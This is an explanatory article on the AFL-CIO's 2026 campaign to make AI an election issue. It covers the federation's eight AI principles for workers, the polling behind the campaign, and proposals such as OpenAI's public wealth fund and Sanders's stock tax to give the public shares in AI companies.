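# The AFL-CIO's plan to make AI an election issue, and its doubts about government stakes in AI companies

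## What the AFL-CIO is and what was at issue in June 2026

The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. It left its June 2026 convention in Minneapolis with a plan to make artificial intelligence an election issue, first in that November's congressional midterms and then in the 2028 presidential race. Its president, Liz Shuler, described the plan in an interview with Eleanor Mueller of the news site Semafor. She was also skeptical of a proposal, with backers on the left and the right, that the leading AI companies give shares to the federal government so that ordinary Americans get some of the returns. Shuler said the federation had taken no position on the proposal, but that it had not "necessarily been our vision" of a better economy for workers.

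### How the federation works

The AFL-CIO is a federation of unions, formed in 1955 when two rivals, the American Federation of Labor and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, merged. A union organizes the workers of a trade, a company or an industry and negotiates with their employers. In June 2026 the federation had 65 member unions representing 15 million workers, according to the AFL-CIO's (2026) news release on Shuler's reelection. Four years earlier it had 57. The largest addition was the Service Employees International Union, with 2 million service and care workers, which rejoined in January 2025 after about twenty years outside. Membership is voluntary, and some big unions don't belong. The Teamsters, who left in 2005, were not on the list of affiliates in the AFL-CIO's *2025 Year-End Report* (2025).

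That list includes miners, teachers, air traffic controllers, screen actors, nurses and professional hockey players, whose stakes in AI differ. Members of the construction unions, or building trades, work on data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems. Unions of writers or office staff have more reason to worry about what those systems produce. Shuler told Mueller that delegates debated the data centers on the convention floor.

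Such matters are settled at the convention, where delegates elected by the affiliates' members meet every four years to set broad policy and choose the officers, according to the website of the Delaware AFL-CIO, a state branch. In Minneapolis, the delegates elected a president, a secretary-treasurer and 55 vice presidents on the first day and set aside the next three days for the political agenda, recruitment and AI, as Nesterak reported in *AFL-CIO president aims to unionize 2 million workers in 5 years* (2026). The officers and vice presidents form an Executive Council, which governs the federation until the next convention. Shuler ran unopposed for president. She expressed her doubts about equity only in an answer to a reporter, which has less standing than a vote of the delegates or the Council.

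The federation leaves strikes and collective bargaining, the negotiation of a binding contract between a union and an employer, to its affiliates. This division is clearest in the AFL-CIO's (2022) rules for its 51 state federations, which include Puerto Rico's. A state federation may not order a local union to strike or take a strike vote, and it may not start a boycott. It may join a negotiation or labor dispute only if the national union involved asks or consents. Its job is to promote laws that favor workers, oppose laws that hurt them, and get people to register and vote. It must follow AFL-CIO policy in national affairs, and the AFL-CIO's president can discipline a state federation that doesn't, up to revoking its charter.

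So the federation has a good deal of power over the politics of its state branches but hardly any over what an affiliate asks of an employer. If the delegates want a person to review every firing that software recommends, the federation can lobby a legislature to require it and set all its state branches to work on the same bill. But only affiliates such as the Communications Workers or the Teachers can negotiate that clause into a contract, one employer at a time, and they may decide to use their bargaining strength on pay instead.

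In 2025 the AFL-CIO's strike support staff helped unions with more than 100 contract campaigns and strikes, though the unions themselves decided whether to strike. By the federation's own count, those campaigns and strikes affected about 1.3 million workers.

### Political methods

Most of the AFL-CIO's own work is political in a broad sense. It lobbies Congress and the state legislatures. With its affiliates and allies, it filed or assisted in dozens of lawsuits against the Trump administration in 2025. It also trains union members to run for office, and 273 of them won that year, mostly in local and state races.

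It also endorses candidates. A state federation needs two-thirds of the votes cast to support or oppose a candidate, and otherwise stays neutral. When an issue divides the affiliates, a little over a third of the votes can therefore block either position. If the best candidate in a race has a doubtful record on labor, the state federation can give a "limited endorsement" that states its reservations. Only the national AFL-CIO endorses candidates for president, and the state federations must follow its decision.

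The AFL-CIO then reaches members through its state and local labor councils, which number nearly 500, according to the Arizona AFL-CIO's *Who We Are* page. The North Shore AFL-CIO, the council for the Cleveland area, offers its members canvassing shifts, flyers and yard signs. If a local union there sends in its letterhead and a signature, the national AFL-CIO will mail a letter from the local to its members free of charge.

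Shuler wanted 1,500 people in place by early July 2026, each of whom would recruit 15 more, for a total of 22,500. If each of those brought in eight others by Labor Day, the total would reach about 180,000, Gruenberg reported in *Unions to mobilize army of 22,500 election workers by July 3* (2026) for the pro-labor site People's World. The goal was to raise turnout in union households, those with at least one union member, from 14 million voters in 2022 to 16 million.

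The Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU), an affiliate, has quantified the reason. The three closest Senate races of 2024, in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, were decided by a combined 63,000 votes, while 493,000 union members and relatives did not vote. In the three closest House races that Republicans won, the combined margin was 7,000 votes and the nonvoters numbered 26,000. The comparison overstates the unions' potential influence, because union households don't vote as a bloc. In November 2026 they favored Democrats by 21 percentage points, according to exit polls that Gruenberg cited in *AFL-CIO* (2026). If all the 2024 nonvoters had turned out, which never happens, and had split that way, Democrats would have netted about 104,000 votes in the three Senate states, more than the combined margin, but only about 5,500 in the three House seats, less than the combined margin.

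A labor scholar wrote in Fortune (2026) that union members make up a larger share of voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Nevada, all swing states, than in the country at large. The article added that most union members still voted for Democrats in 2024, but at a far lower rate than in the 1960s.

### How many workers a contract can reach

Union voters made up 15% of the electorate in November 2026, a record according to Gruenberg, but only 10.0% of wage and salary workers, or 14.7 million people, belonged to a union in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). In 1983, the first year with comparable figures, 20.1% belonged to a union, or 17.7 million people.

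The national total is smaller than the 15 million members the AFL-CIO claims for its affiliates alone. The federation's figure includes retired members, whereas the Bureau asks a sample of households about their current jobs.

About half of the 14.7 million union members work for government, where 32.9% of workers belong to unions. In private companies, 5.9% do. The rate is even lower in industries that consist largely of desk work, which today's AI systems do best, such as finance (0.8%), insurance (1.2%), and professional and technical services (1.3%). Among private industries, membership is highest in utilities (17.8%) and in transportation and warehousing (13.6%).

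Union contracts cover somewhat more workers than unions have members, because they apply to everyone in the group the union bargains for, whether or not they have joined. Unions represented 16.5 million workers in 2025, or 11.2% of all workers and 6.8% of those in the private sector, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*. The institute, a think tank friendly to unions, emphasizes that this was 463,000 more than the year before. The 2025 survey has no October data because of that autumn's government shutdown. When the institute also left October out of the 2024 figures, the increase was still 439,000.

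That leaves 130.2 million wage and salary workers, nearly nine in ten, without union representation. Even if every union won the AI contract clause it wanted, these workers would have no claim under it. Some might still gain indirectly, as the institute says they do with wages, because nonunion employers tend to keep up with union employers where unions are strong.

Growth won't change this soon. Shuler told the convention that unions would organize at least 2 million workers in five years. If unions lost no members in that time and the workforce stayed the same size, the membership rate would rise from 10.0% to about 11.4%. Many more workers want a union. In surveys, 43% of nonunion workers say they would vote for one, which the institute estimates is 56 million people. But even after workers vote for a union, federal law only requires their employer to bargain in good faith, not to reach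 an agreement, and most new unions still have no contract after a year. A law on AI at work can cover nonunion workers too, which is probably the best reason for a federation of unions to spend so much of its effort on legislatures.

### What a share gives its owner

The plans to give the public shares in AI companies would also reach people without a union, but through ownership. A share is a part of the ownership of a company. If a company has 1,000 shares worth $100 each, it is worth $100,000, and a public fund that receives 50 of those shares has an equity stake of 5%.

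If the company makes a profit of $10,000 in a year, it might keep $6,000 to expand and pay the other $4,000 to its owners, or $4 a share. These payments are called dividends, and the fund would receive $200. A company that reinvests all its profit pays no dividends.

Now suppose investors expect better years ahead and the share price rises to $150. The fund's shares, which were worth $5,000, are now worth $7,500. The $2,500 gain exists only on paper until the fund sells, and the price can also fall, to nothing if the company fails. At AI companies, changes in the share price can be much larger than any dividend. Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had grown to roughly $74 billion on paper by June 2026, as Brady noted in *Can unions power the AI economy?* (2026).

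Shares usually carry votes as well. At the shareholders' meeting, the owners elect the directors and approve large decisions such as a merger. With one vote per share, the fund has 50 of the 1,000 votes, which gives it some influence but is far too few to decide anything alone. Some companies also issue shares without votes, and a stake made up of those would give the fund only a financial return.

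A 5% tax on the same profit would bring the government $500, which is more than the dividend, and the government would get it even if the company paid its owners nothing. But the government would not share in the rise from $100 to $150, and it would have no votes.

A wage rise goes to the workers instead of the owners. If the company's five clerks bargain for $400 more a year each, they receive $2,000 in total and the profit drops to $8,000. The public fund, as an owner, loses a little. This makes public ownership awkward for a union, because a fund that depends on dividends has, in this narrow sense, an interest in the clerks' pay staying low.

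A regulation can require a manager to review each dismissal that software proposes, and it binds the company whoever owns it. The review takes some of the manager's time and gives the clerk a person to argue with. Unions call limits of this kind guardrails, whether they are in a law or a contract. The fund could not use its 50 votes to require the review unless many other owners agreed. But the review would not pay anyone a dividend, or financially support a clerk whom the manager dismissed anyway.

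Mueller suggested to Shuler that the federation cared more about how companies create their returns than about the returns themselves, and Shuler agreed. The equity plans start with the returns. Together, the two approaches raise the questions of who receives the income from AI and who decides how employers use it at work. Answering one may do little to resolve the other.

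## How AI became an AFL-CIO campaign, October 2025 to May 2026

On October 15, 2025, eight months before the Minneapolis convention, the AFL-CIO launched the Workers First Initiative on AI, which consists of eight principles and a nationwide program of education and mobilization. In its news release, the AFL-CIO, which then had 63 affiliates, called this the first comprehensive labor agenda on AI. It tied the initiative to a task force of state federations that it had started that summer to push for state and local AI laws. Lorena Gonzalez and Chrissy Lynch, the heads of its California and Massachusetts branches, led the task force.

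The AFL-CIO was already bargaining, lobbying and cooperating with an AI company before it began to press candidates on AI. In *The Workers First AI Summit* (2026), Shuler traces the federation's interest in the subject to a commission on the future of work in 2017 and to the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which she founded in 2021. In December 2023 the federation made an agreement with Microsoft, and the two now work together on training and on policies for responsible AI, Brady reported. Shuler told Brady that companies should "get workers in the lab" while they develop a technology.

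### The eight principles

Under the principles in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an insurance company that wanted software to score its clerks' phone calls would have to negotiate with the clerks' union before introducing it. The company could not use the software to fight the union, for instance to flag calls in which a clerk says the word "union." If the software later replaced some of the clerks, they would be entitled to advance notice, retraining, income support and help finding other work. The AFL-CIO doesn't specify how many days' notice they would get or who would pay for the support. Federal law already requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but it doesn't cover smaller cuts.

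That is the bargaining principle, the first on the AFL-CIO's list. The second is guardrails on harmful uses. The company would have to tell the clerks what data it collects about them and get their consent. If the software recommended a dismissal, a person would have to review it, and the clerk could appeal. The same would apply to automated decisions on hiring, pay, schedules and discipline. The company would have to test the software before and during use, and could not punish a clerk for appealing or reporting harm.

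A separate principle on transparency and accountability gives more detail on how the review would work. Workers would get an explanation they can understand and could override the software using their professional judgment, which matters most in jobs such as nursing, where an error can kill someone. Employers and AI companies whose systems harm workers would be legally liable, with penalties large enough to deter them. The AFL-CIO wants the human review to be meaningful but doesn't define "meaningful". A law or contract based on the principle would need to specify how much time, information and authority the reviewer must have, because otherwise a manager who approves 200 recommendations in an afternoon could be said to have reviewed them.

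The AFL-CIO wants stronger copyright protection for writers, actors, musicians and athletes, and control for them over their voices and likenesses. AI companies would need explicit consent before training a model on someone's creative work, and would have to pay for its use. In practice this means licenses, probably negotiated in bulk by unions or publishers, because a model trains on too many works to clear one by one.

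Under the training principle, employers and unions would jointly run AI courses, including registered apprenticeships, in place of what the AFL-CIO calls "low-quality band-aid training programs." The federation has an institutional interest in this because much of the work would go to the unions' own training centers, which it describes as the country's largest training institution after the Department of Defense.

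Workers and unions would take part from the start in any AI research project the government funds. The leading AI companies fund most of their research privately, so this condition would not cover much of it, and unions would have to rely on voluntary agreements like the one with Microsoft for the rest. Government purchasing gives the public more leverage, and the principle covering it would also apply where unions are strongest. A city that wanted AI to process benefit claims would have to involve its employees' unions early, and it could not buy a system that was unsafe or made the service worse.

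The eighth principle, on civil rights and democracy, would bar automated decisions that exclude people because of their race, gender, age or disability, at work or elsewhere. It would also impose "serious consequences" for using deepfakes and other AI-made falsehoods to undermine elections.

None of the AFL-CIO's eight principles includes public ownership of AI companies. The federation writes that AI should benefit everyone, "not just tech billionaires and corporate shareholders." But under its principles, people would receive money as wages, license fees, income support or compensation for harm. These payments all depend on someone's work or on an injury, whereas a public fund would pay people because they are citizens.

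The principles also differ in who could put them into effect. A union can win notice, human review or training in a contract, but only for the workers it represents. Legal liability, purchasing rules and conditions on research money have to come from government. The AFL-CIO therefore could not get its whole program through bargaining, even with willing employers.

When the campaign launched in October 2025, Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* pointed out that researchers at the Yale Budget Lab had found no clear disruption of the labor market nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. This counts against urgency about mass unemployment, but it has less bearing on monitoring, automated discipline or the copying of an actor's voice, which can harm people who keep their jobs. The picture of layoffs had also begun to change by March 2026, when employers gave AI as a reason for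 a quarter of the job cuts they announced, according to Weykamp (2026) in *Punching In*, a Bloomberg Law column. But employers choose which reasons to give, and AI can be a more flattering one than poor sales.

### From a summit to the elections

The first AI event of 2026 was a local summit, which the federation's Cleveland-area council held with Case Western Reserve University on February 20. The North Shore AFL-CIO's *Workers First Summit on Artificial Intelligence* page describes the summit as building on the October initiative.

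In March, President Trump sent Congress a framework for a federal AI law. It included online safeguards for children and faster permits for data centers, but no protection against discrimination at work, Weykamp noted. Union leaders objected to its call for Congress to overturn state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). The White House and the unions were close on digital replicas, as the framework would protect people against unauthorized use of their voice or likeness, a priority for the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA.

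The national Workers First AI Summit followed on March 26 in a Washington hotel ballroom. Two days earlier, technology executives, administration officials and members of Congress had met across town at an event that OpenAI, Google and other companies funded, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026). The unions' summit also included the industry. The AFL-CIO's *Workers First AI Summit* site listed a Microsoft policy manager on a panel with Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers. Other announced speakers were an Amazon worker from Alabama, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna and Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Shuler said the aim was to find "unconventional partnerships" and build a large coalition, according to the federation's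 account, *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (2026).

That spring, 40 organizations from the coalition, led by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and three others, sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the center of any federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed after the letter went out, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

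At the summit, Shuler presented the principles as a list of things employers could not do, such as watch workers in the bathroom, take their data without consent or "fire us by app." In remarks published in NABET-CWA's *CWA President Claude Cummings Jr. Represents CWA at AFL-CIO AI Symposium*, Claude Cummings, president of the Communications Workers of America, argued that the same kind of flawed software also decides people's credit scores and mortgages. This argument was politically useful because nearly everyone applies for credit, including the large majority of workers who have no union contract.

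On April 16 Shuler appeared at a press conference with Senator Bernie Sanders, Weingarten and Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers. Shuler called the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous." Shapero reported in The Hill (*Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*) that Fain compared the promises about AI to those about the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many people blame for the loss of factory jobs. The AFL-CIO had made the same comparison in its principles.

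The speakers agreed more about the danger of AI than about the remedy. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, Sanders wanted Congress to halt data center construction while it studied the effects of AI, and was gathering labor leaders to press for this. The AFL-CIO's principles do not include such a halt, which would have taken work away from members of the building trades. Fain, who said the working class "has to get our fair share," has pressed for a 32-hour week. That is another way to divide the gains from AI, since workers would get free time in return for higher productivity.

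Shuler tied the AI campaign to the elections in a speech at the National Press Club on April 28. Shuler called AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" and said the AFL-CIO would press politicians of both parties on it in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential race. The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* quotes Shuler's warning to politicians: "We don't care if you're Gavin Newsom or Donald Trump." Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, was a likely presidential candidate. The speech presented the choice between workers and Big Tech that the convention put into a resolution in June.

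Some of the evidence in the speech was imprecise. Shuler cited a bank's estimate that AI would displace 7% of American workers, and multiplied this by a workforce of 163 million to get 12 million people, though the product is closer to 11.4 million. Shuler said this would happen in "the next few years," but the estimate, from Goldman Sachs, was for the next ten, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, that is a little over a million people a year, and some of them would find other jobs.

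Shuler also described a worker who died on the job after a decision by an AI system. In the National Press Club's account, an algorithm had refused to reassign an Amazon worker with back pain. In Broadband Breakfast's account, a worker who reported feeling ill received an automated instruction to keep working or risk being fired. Neither account names the worker or the place, so the case is weak evidence for a general claim about AI and safety, though it illustrates well why unions want a person in charge.

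The federation's door-to-door canvassing did not yet reflect its president's emphasis on AI. ATU slides on the AFL-CIO's 2026 election program include two scripts for an early round of canvassing. In one, canvassers ask voters which living costs worry them most, and in the other, they offer a choice of nine issues, including job security, low wages, crime and health care. AI is on neither list, although the same slides advertise a workshop for volunteers on the economics of AI.

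### What the May 2026 poll measured

On May 12 the AFL-CIO published *New Polling*, a release presenting the research behind the figures in Shuler's speech. The main part was a survey by David Binder Research, a firm that has long worked for Democratic candidates. The release also drew on focus groups and on surveys by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization. Shuler called the results "a mandate to deliver" in the release.

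The firm questioned 1,164 registered voters in mid-April, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. It oversampled union members, questioning 364 so that it could analyze them separately, and weighted the results to correct for this. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. At the Press Club, Shuler had described the survey as lasting four months and covering more than 1,200 workers. The margin of error fits the smaller number better, since for a simple random sample it is about 98 divided by the square root of the sample size, which gives 2.9 points for 1,164 people and 2.8 for 1,200. The larger figure may include other parts of the research. Registered voters also include retirees and others without jobs, so "workers" is not quite accurate.

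The most quoted result was that 95% opposed letting AI decide on hiring, firing or pay. The National Press Club reported that 95% said AI should not be used for these purposes at all, while Broadband Breakfast reported that they wanted a human, not a machine, to make the decision. People's World quotes the item itself, "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues that affect individual workers. A company could meet that requirement and still have software reject most applicants' résumés, as long as a manager signed off on the list. The 95% figure therefore shows support for the human review in the AFL-CIO's principles, but not for a ban on AI in personnel decisions.

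The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* lists lower numbers from Data for Progress, which asked about similar subjects.

| Subject | David Binder Research | Data for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Workers should know if AI monitors them | 94% | 85% |
| Humans should decide or oversee | 95% | 79% |
| Workers should have a say in the technology | 85% | 72% |

Both surveys found large majorities, but their results differ by 9 to 16 points, several times the margin of error, even though they had the same sponsor. The difference probably comes from the wording and the choice of respondents. The claim that more than nine in ten people favor the AFL-CIO's agenda rests on the more favorable survey.

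Stronger union contracts had about 75% support in the Binder survey, the lowest figure for any of the protections, People's World reported. Bargaining is the first of the AFL-CIO's principles, but respondents supported it less than the protections it might win for them.

In the survey, 94% of respondents thought that workers should know about monitoring. Only 7% of those with jobs said that their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitored them, while 70% said that it had not. The ratio of 70 to 7 compares two answers about disclosure, though the AFL-CIO calls it a 10-to-1 gap between what workers expect and what employers tell them. The 70% also doesn't show how many workers are monitored secretly, because an employer that doesn't monitor anyone with AI has nothing to disclose. Only about half of the respondents said that their employer used AI at all, so if both questions went to the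 same people, at least 20 of the 70 points came from workers who had not reported any AI at their workplace. The survey does show that very few workers remember being told about monitoring, which is a reasonable argument for a disclosure rule.

The AFL-CIO also reported that unions were the only institution with positive net trust (the share of favorable answers minus the share of unfavorable ones), at +26. It is unclear from the release whether the number comes from this survey or an earlier one. It matches the figures in People's World, where 38% of voters rated unions positively on AI and jobs and 12% rated them negatively. The other half gave neither answer. The 38% was still well ahead of the Democratic Party's 17%, the Republicans' 10% and employers' 6%.

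The "only institution" claim can hold only for the institutions on the pollsters' list. In June 2026, Gallup (2026) asked Americans how much confidence they had in a longer list of institutions, without mentioning AI. It found that 26% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in organized labor, compared with 67% for small business, 61% for the military, 20% for large technology companies and 9% for Congress. Unions were therefore more trusted than the companies and politicians they were arguing with, which is what the campaign needed, but less trusted than some other institutions.

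### Why agreement may not move votes

A poll by an interested sponsor can still be sound. A professional firm has a reputation to protect, and no plausible wording turns a minority into 94%, so it is fair to conclude that hardly anyone objects to telling workers about monitoring. The AFL-CIO also found gaps of only 3 to 6 points between Democrats and Republicans on transparency, human oversight and worker voice, which is rare in American polling. But the sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which results to publish. The items quoted from the survey offer a protection without mentioning any drawback, and people tend to accept such offers. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reported a poll of workers in which even the least popular of the proposed AI policies, a tax on large companies that replace workers, got 69%.

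Sponsors on the other side can do the same. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 National Survey on Unions* (2025), for which another firm interviewed 1,000 registered voters, found that people liked unions in the abstract but were skeptical of specific union-backed proposals. Later in 2026, Gallup, which has no stake in the matter, found a somewhat similar gap among Republicans. Although 52% approved of unions, 49% wanted them to have less influence and only 19% wanted them to have more, according to Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (2026).

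Pollsters without ties to the labor movement confirmed the concern about work. In a Milken Institute-Harris Poll that Fortune (2026) covered in May, 80% of Americans wanted the government to act on AI and jobs. Feelings about the technology itself were more divided. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reported on a HarrisX survey for the job-training nonprofit Merit America, in which 48% of workers earning less than $50,000 a year saw potential in AI and 52% were fearful or unsure what it would do to their jobs. Shuler's line that unions are "anti-greed" and not "anti-technology" suits an electorate with these views better than outright opposition to AI would.

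These majorities don't show that AI decides votes. A voter may support a rule requiring a human to review every firing and still choose a candidate who opposes it, because the voter agrees with that candidate on taxes or immigration. If both candidates support the rule, it gives the voter no reason to prefer either. To find out how much an issue matters to voters, a pollster has to compare it with other issues, for example by asking people to rank them.

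Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works mainly for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people in March. Nearly four in five were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses due to AI. Yet Gizmodo reported that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance. It had risen more than any other issue over the past year, and had passed guns, abortion and climate change. For the AFL-CIO, this was a reason to start early, with 2028 as the better prospect, and not to expect AI to outweigh the cost of living in the coming midterms.

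The polls also covered who should receive the income from AI, which the eight principles mostly leave to bargaining. In the Data for Progress research, 78% said that workers should share in the profits AI creates. But in an Ipsos survey for the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, only 6% of workers thought that most or all of the benefits of AI at work would go to workers, while 51% thought it would only or mostly benefit owners and executives. Sharing the profits could mean higher pay, bonuses or stock for a company's own employees. It could also mean a stake for the public, which several politicians and AI companies had begun to propose by that spring.

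## The plans to give the public shares in AI companies, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump each suggested giving the public a stake in AI companies. Their plans differed most in whether the companies could refuse and whether the public's shares would carry votes. OpenAI left both points open. Trump spoke of a voluntary partnership, while Sanders wanted a tax that would transfer half of each large AI company to the public, with voting rights.

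### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper on April 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The public owns such a fund, and its returns go to citizens or public spending. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the fund should give every citizen, including those with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth." The fund could hold diversified long-term assets and send the returns directly to citizens.

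OpenAI's 13-page paper doesn't specify the fund's size, a formula for filling it, how it would be run or who would vote any shares it held. OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to seed it. The cost would fall on the companies' current owners if the companies donated shares, or on taxpayers if Congress bought the assets. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

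The paper also lists higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and lasting AI profits, so OpenAI did not present the fund as a substitute for taxation. It urges employers to share their savings from AI with workers as "efficiency dividends", such as larger retirement contributions or a trial four-day week. These would come from a worker's own employer, like the gains a union bargains for, but employers would not be required to provide them.

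### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders outlined a much larger plan in the Senate on June 1, according to Thomson Reuters, and introduced it as a bill on June 18. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time 50% stock tax on large AI companies, which they would pay in shares instead of cash.

The idea came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis. *Sharing the Algorithm*, their 2025 law review article, argued that AI companies had built their products, often without permission, from text, images and music that the public created. In *The Case for a Public Share in AI*, a 2026 Stanford Law School podcast interview, Polcz said that engineers use inherited knowledge to design an airplane but make it out of metal, whereas a language model consists in a real sense of other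 people's writing.

That argument supports giving the public some claim on the companies, but it doesn't establish how large the claim should be. The professors had proposed only a "non-controlling interest," and Bearer-Friend said in the interview that the 50% rate was Sanders's choice. The professors also preferred stock to cash because a tax on profits collects nothing from a company that reports losses while it grows, as Amazon and Uber did for years. A stock tax gives the public a share of the company's value before the company makes a profit.

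The company in the earlier example has 1,000 shares worth $100 each. Under the bill, it would issue another 1,000 and give them to the Treasury, which would then own 50% of the company. The company would spend no cash and still be worth $100,000, but each share would be worth $50, so the existing owners would pay the tax. A 5% stake would take about 53 new shares, and a 2% stake about 20.

The new shares would have to match the company's existing classes of stock. Some founders keep control through a class with extra votes, and the Treasury would receive half of that class too, giving it half of all the votes.

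Although Sanders calls the tax one-time, the company would continue to owe the fund shares. Whenever it issued more, whether to investors or to employees as pay, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Without this rule the fund's half would shrink with each new issue, but the rule would make it expensive to raise money. Suppose the company in the example, now with 2,000 shares at $50, needs $10,000 from new investors. It would normally sell them 200 shares. Under the bill, it would have to give the fund a free share for each one it sold, so the new investors would pay only $45 a share. They would buy about 222 shares, and the fund would receive another 222.

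The company would then be worth $110,000. The fund's holding would have risen from $50,000 to $55,000, and the original owners' would have fallen from $50,000 to $45,000. In effect, half of every dollar the company raised would go to the fund at the original owners' expense. A company could borrow instead, but the sums are very large. Google's parent, Alphabet, said in June that it would increase its share offerings to $84.75 billion, according to Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026).

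The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, which the bill defines broadly to include data centers, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, and AI models above a certain size. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* pointed out that the government would therefore get half of the AI business of companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. The tax would not phase in gradually, so a company whose AI receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its stock. This gives a growing company a strong reason to stay just below the threshold.

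Many of these companies also have other businesses. Within 90 days, the Federal Trade Commission would have to make each of them move its AI business into a separate company that does nothing else, and only that company would pay the tax. The AI company could not share directors or officers with a non-AI company or belong to one. Read literally, this might force Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic. Large corporate breakups usually take a year or more, and it is unclear what would count as AI business. Google's search engine, for example, now answers many questions with AI. Axios likened the task to separating online business from offline business in 1998.

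### Who would vote the shares

A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. One commissioner would represent labor, and one each would have expertise in large investment funds, AI, and privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance.

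Sanders's staff described the lists as bipartisan in the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The two leaders would write the lists, though the bill requires them to consult senior committee members of both parties on five of the seats. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders would write all seven lists.

The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could put these goals ahead of the company's profits. Public ownership poses a problem for unions, because a fund that depends on dividends gains when wages stay low. The bill partly addresses this by legally requiring the commission to consider workers as well, but it doesn't settle what the commission should do when higher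 wages conflict with larger payments to the public.

With exactly half the votes, the fund would be one vote short of a majority, so if every other owner opposed it, it could block a merger but not force one through. But many small shareholders never vote, so the fund would usually have a majority of the votes cast. Reuters reported Bearer-Friend's view that a stock tax would not give the government a controlling stake. This is plausible for the professors' original design, but much less so for a 50% stake.

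### What the fund could pay

Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people, before subtracting the cost of running the fund. This is the basis for the promise in his office's news release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that everyone in America could receive more than $1,000 a year.

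The $7 trillion figure depends on the bill covering a wide range of companies. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June, and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026). AP (2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion. Half of the three companies' combined value is about $1.8 trillion, a quarter of Sanders's figure, and that includes SpaceX's rocket business, which the tax would not cover. Most of the money would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other technology firms.

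| Public stake | Value | Per person, once | Per person, at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 2% of a $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $176 | $9 |
| 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $1.8 trillion | $5,240 | $262 |
| 50% of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

These are values on paper, and a fund cannot mail shares to households as spending money. If the $350 billion came from company dividends, the companies would have to pay the same amount to the private shareholders who own the other half, for a total of $700 billion a year. By comparison, Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The large chip and cloud companies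 make big profits, but they would have to pay out much more of them.

The fund could also sell shares. The bill says only that no payout may "require" a sale, although Axios read it as forbidding sales. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, says the fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence over the companies. That is too optimistic if sales have to pay for the whole payout. A fund that sold 5% of its remaining shares every year would own about 30% of the companies after ten years instead of 50%. Its value could still rise if share prices grew quickly, but it would have fewer votes.

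Congress would still have to vote for the money each year, because under the bill the 5% is "authorized to be appropriated." Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of checks. Such payments can vary widely from year to year. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and is Sanders's main American example, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

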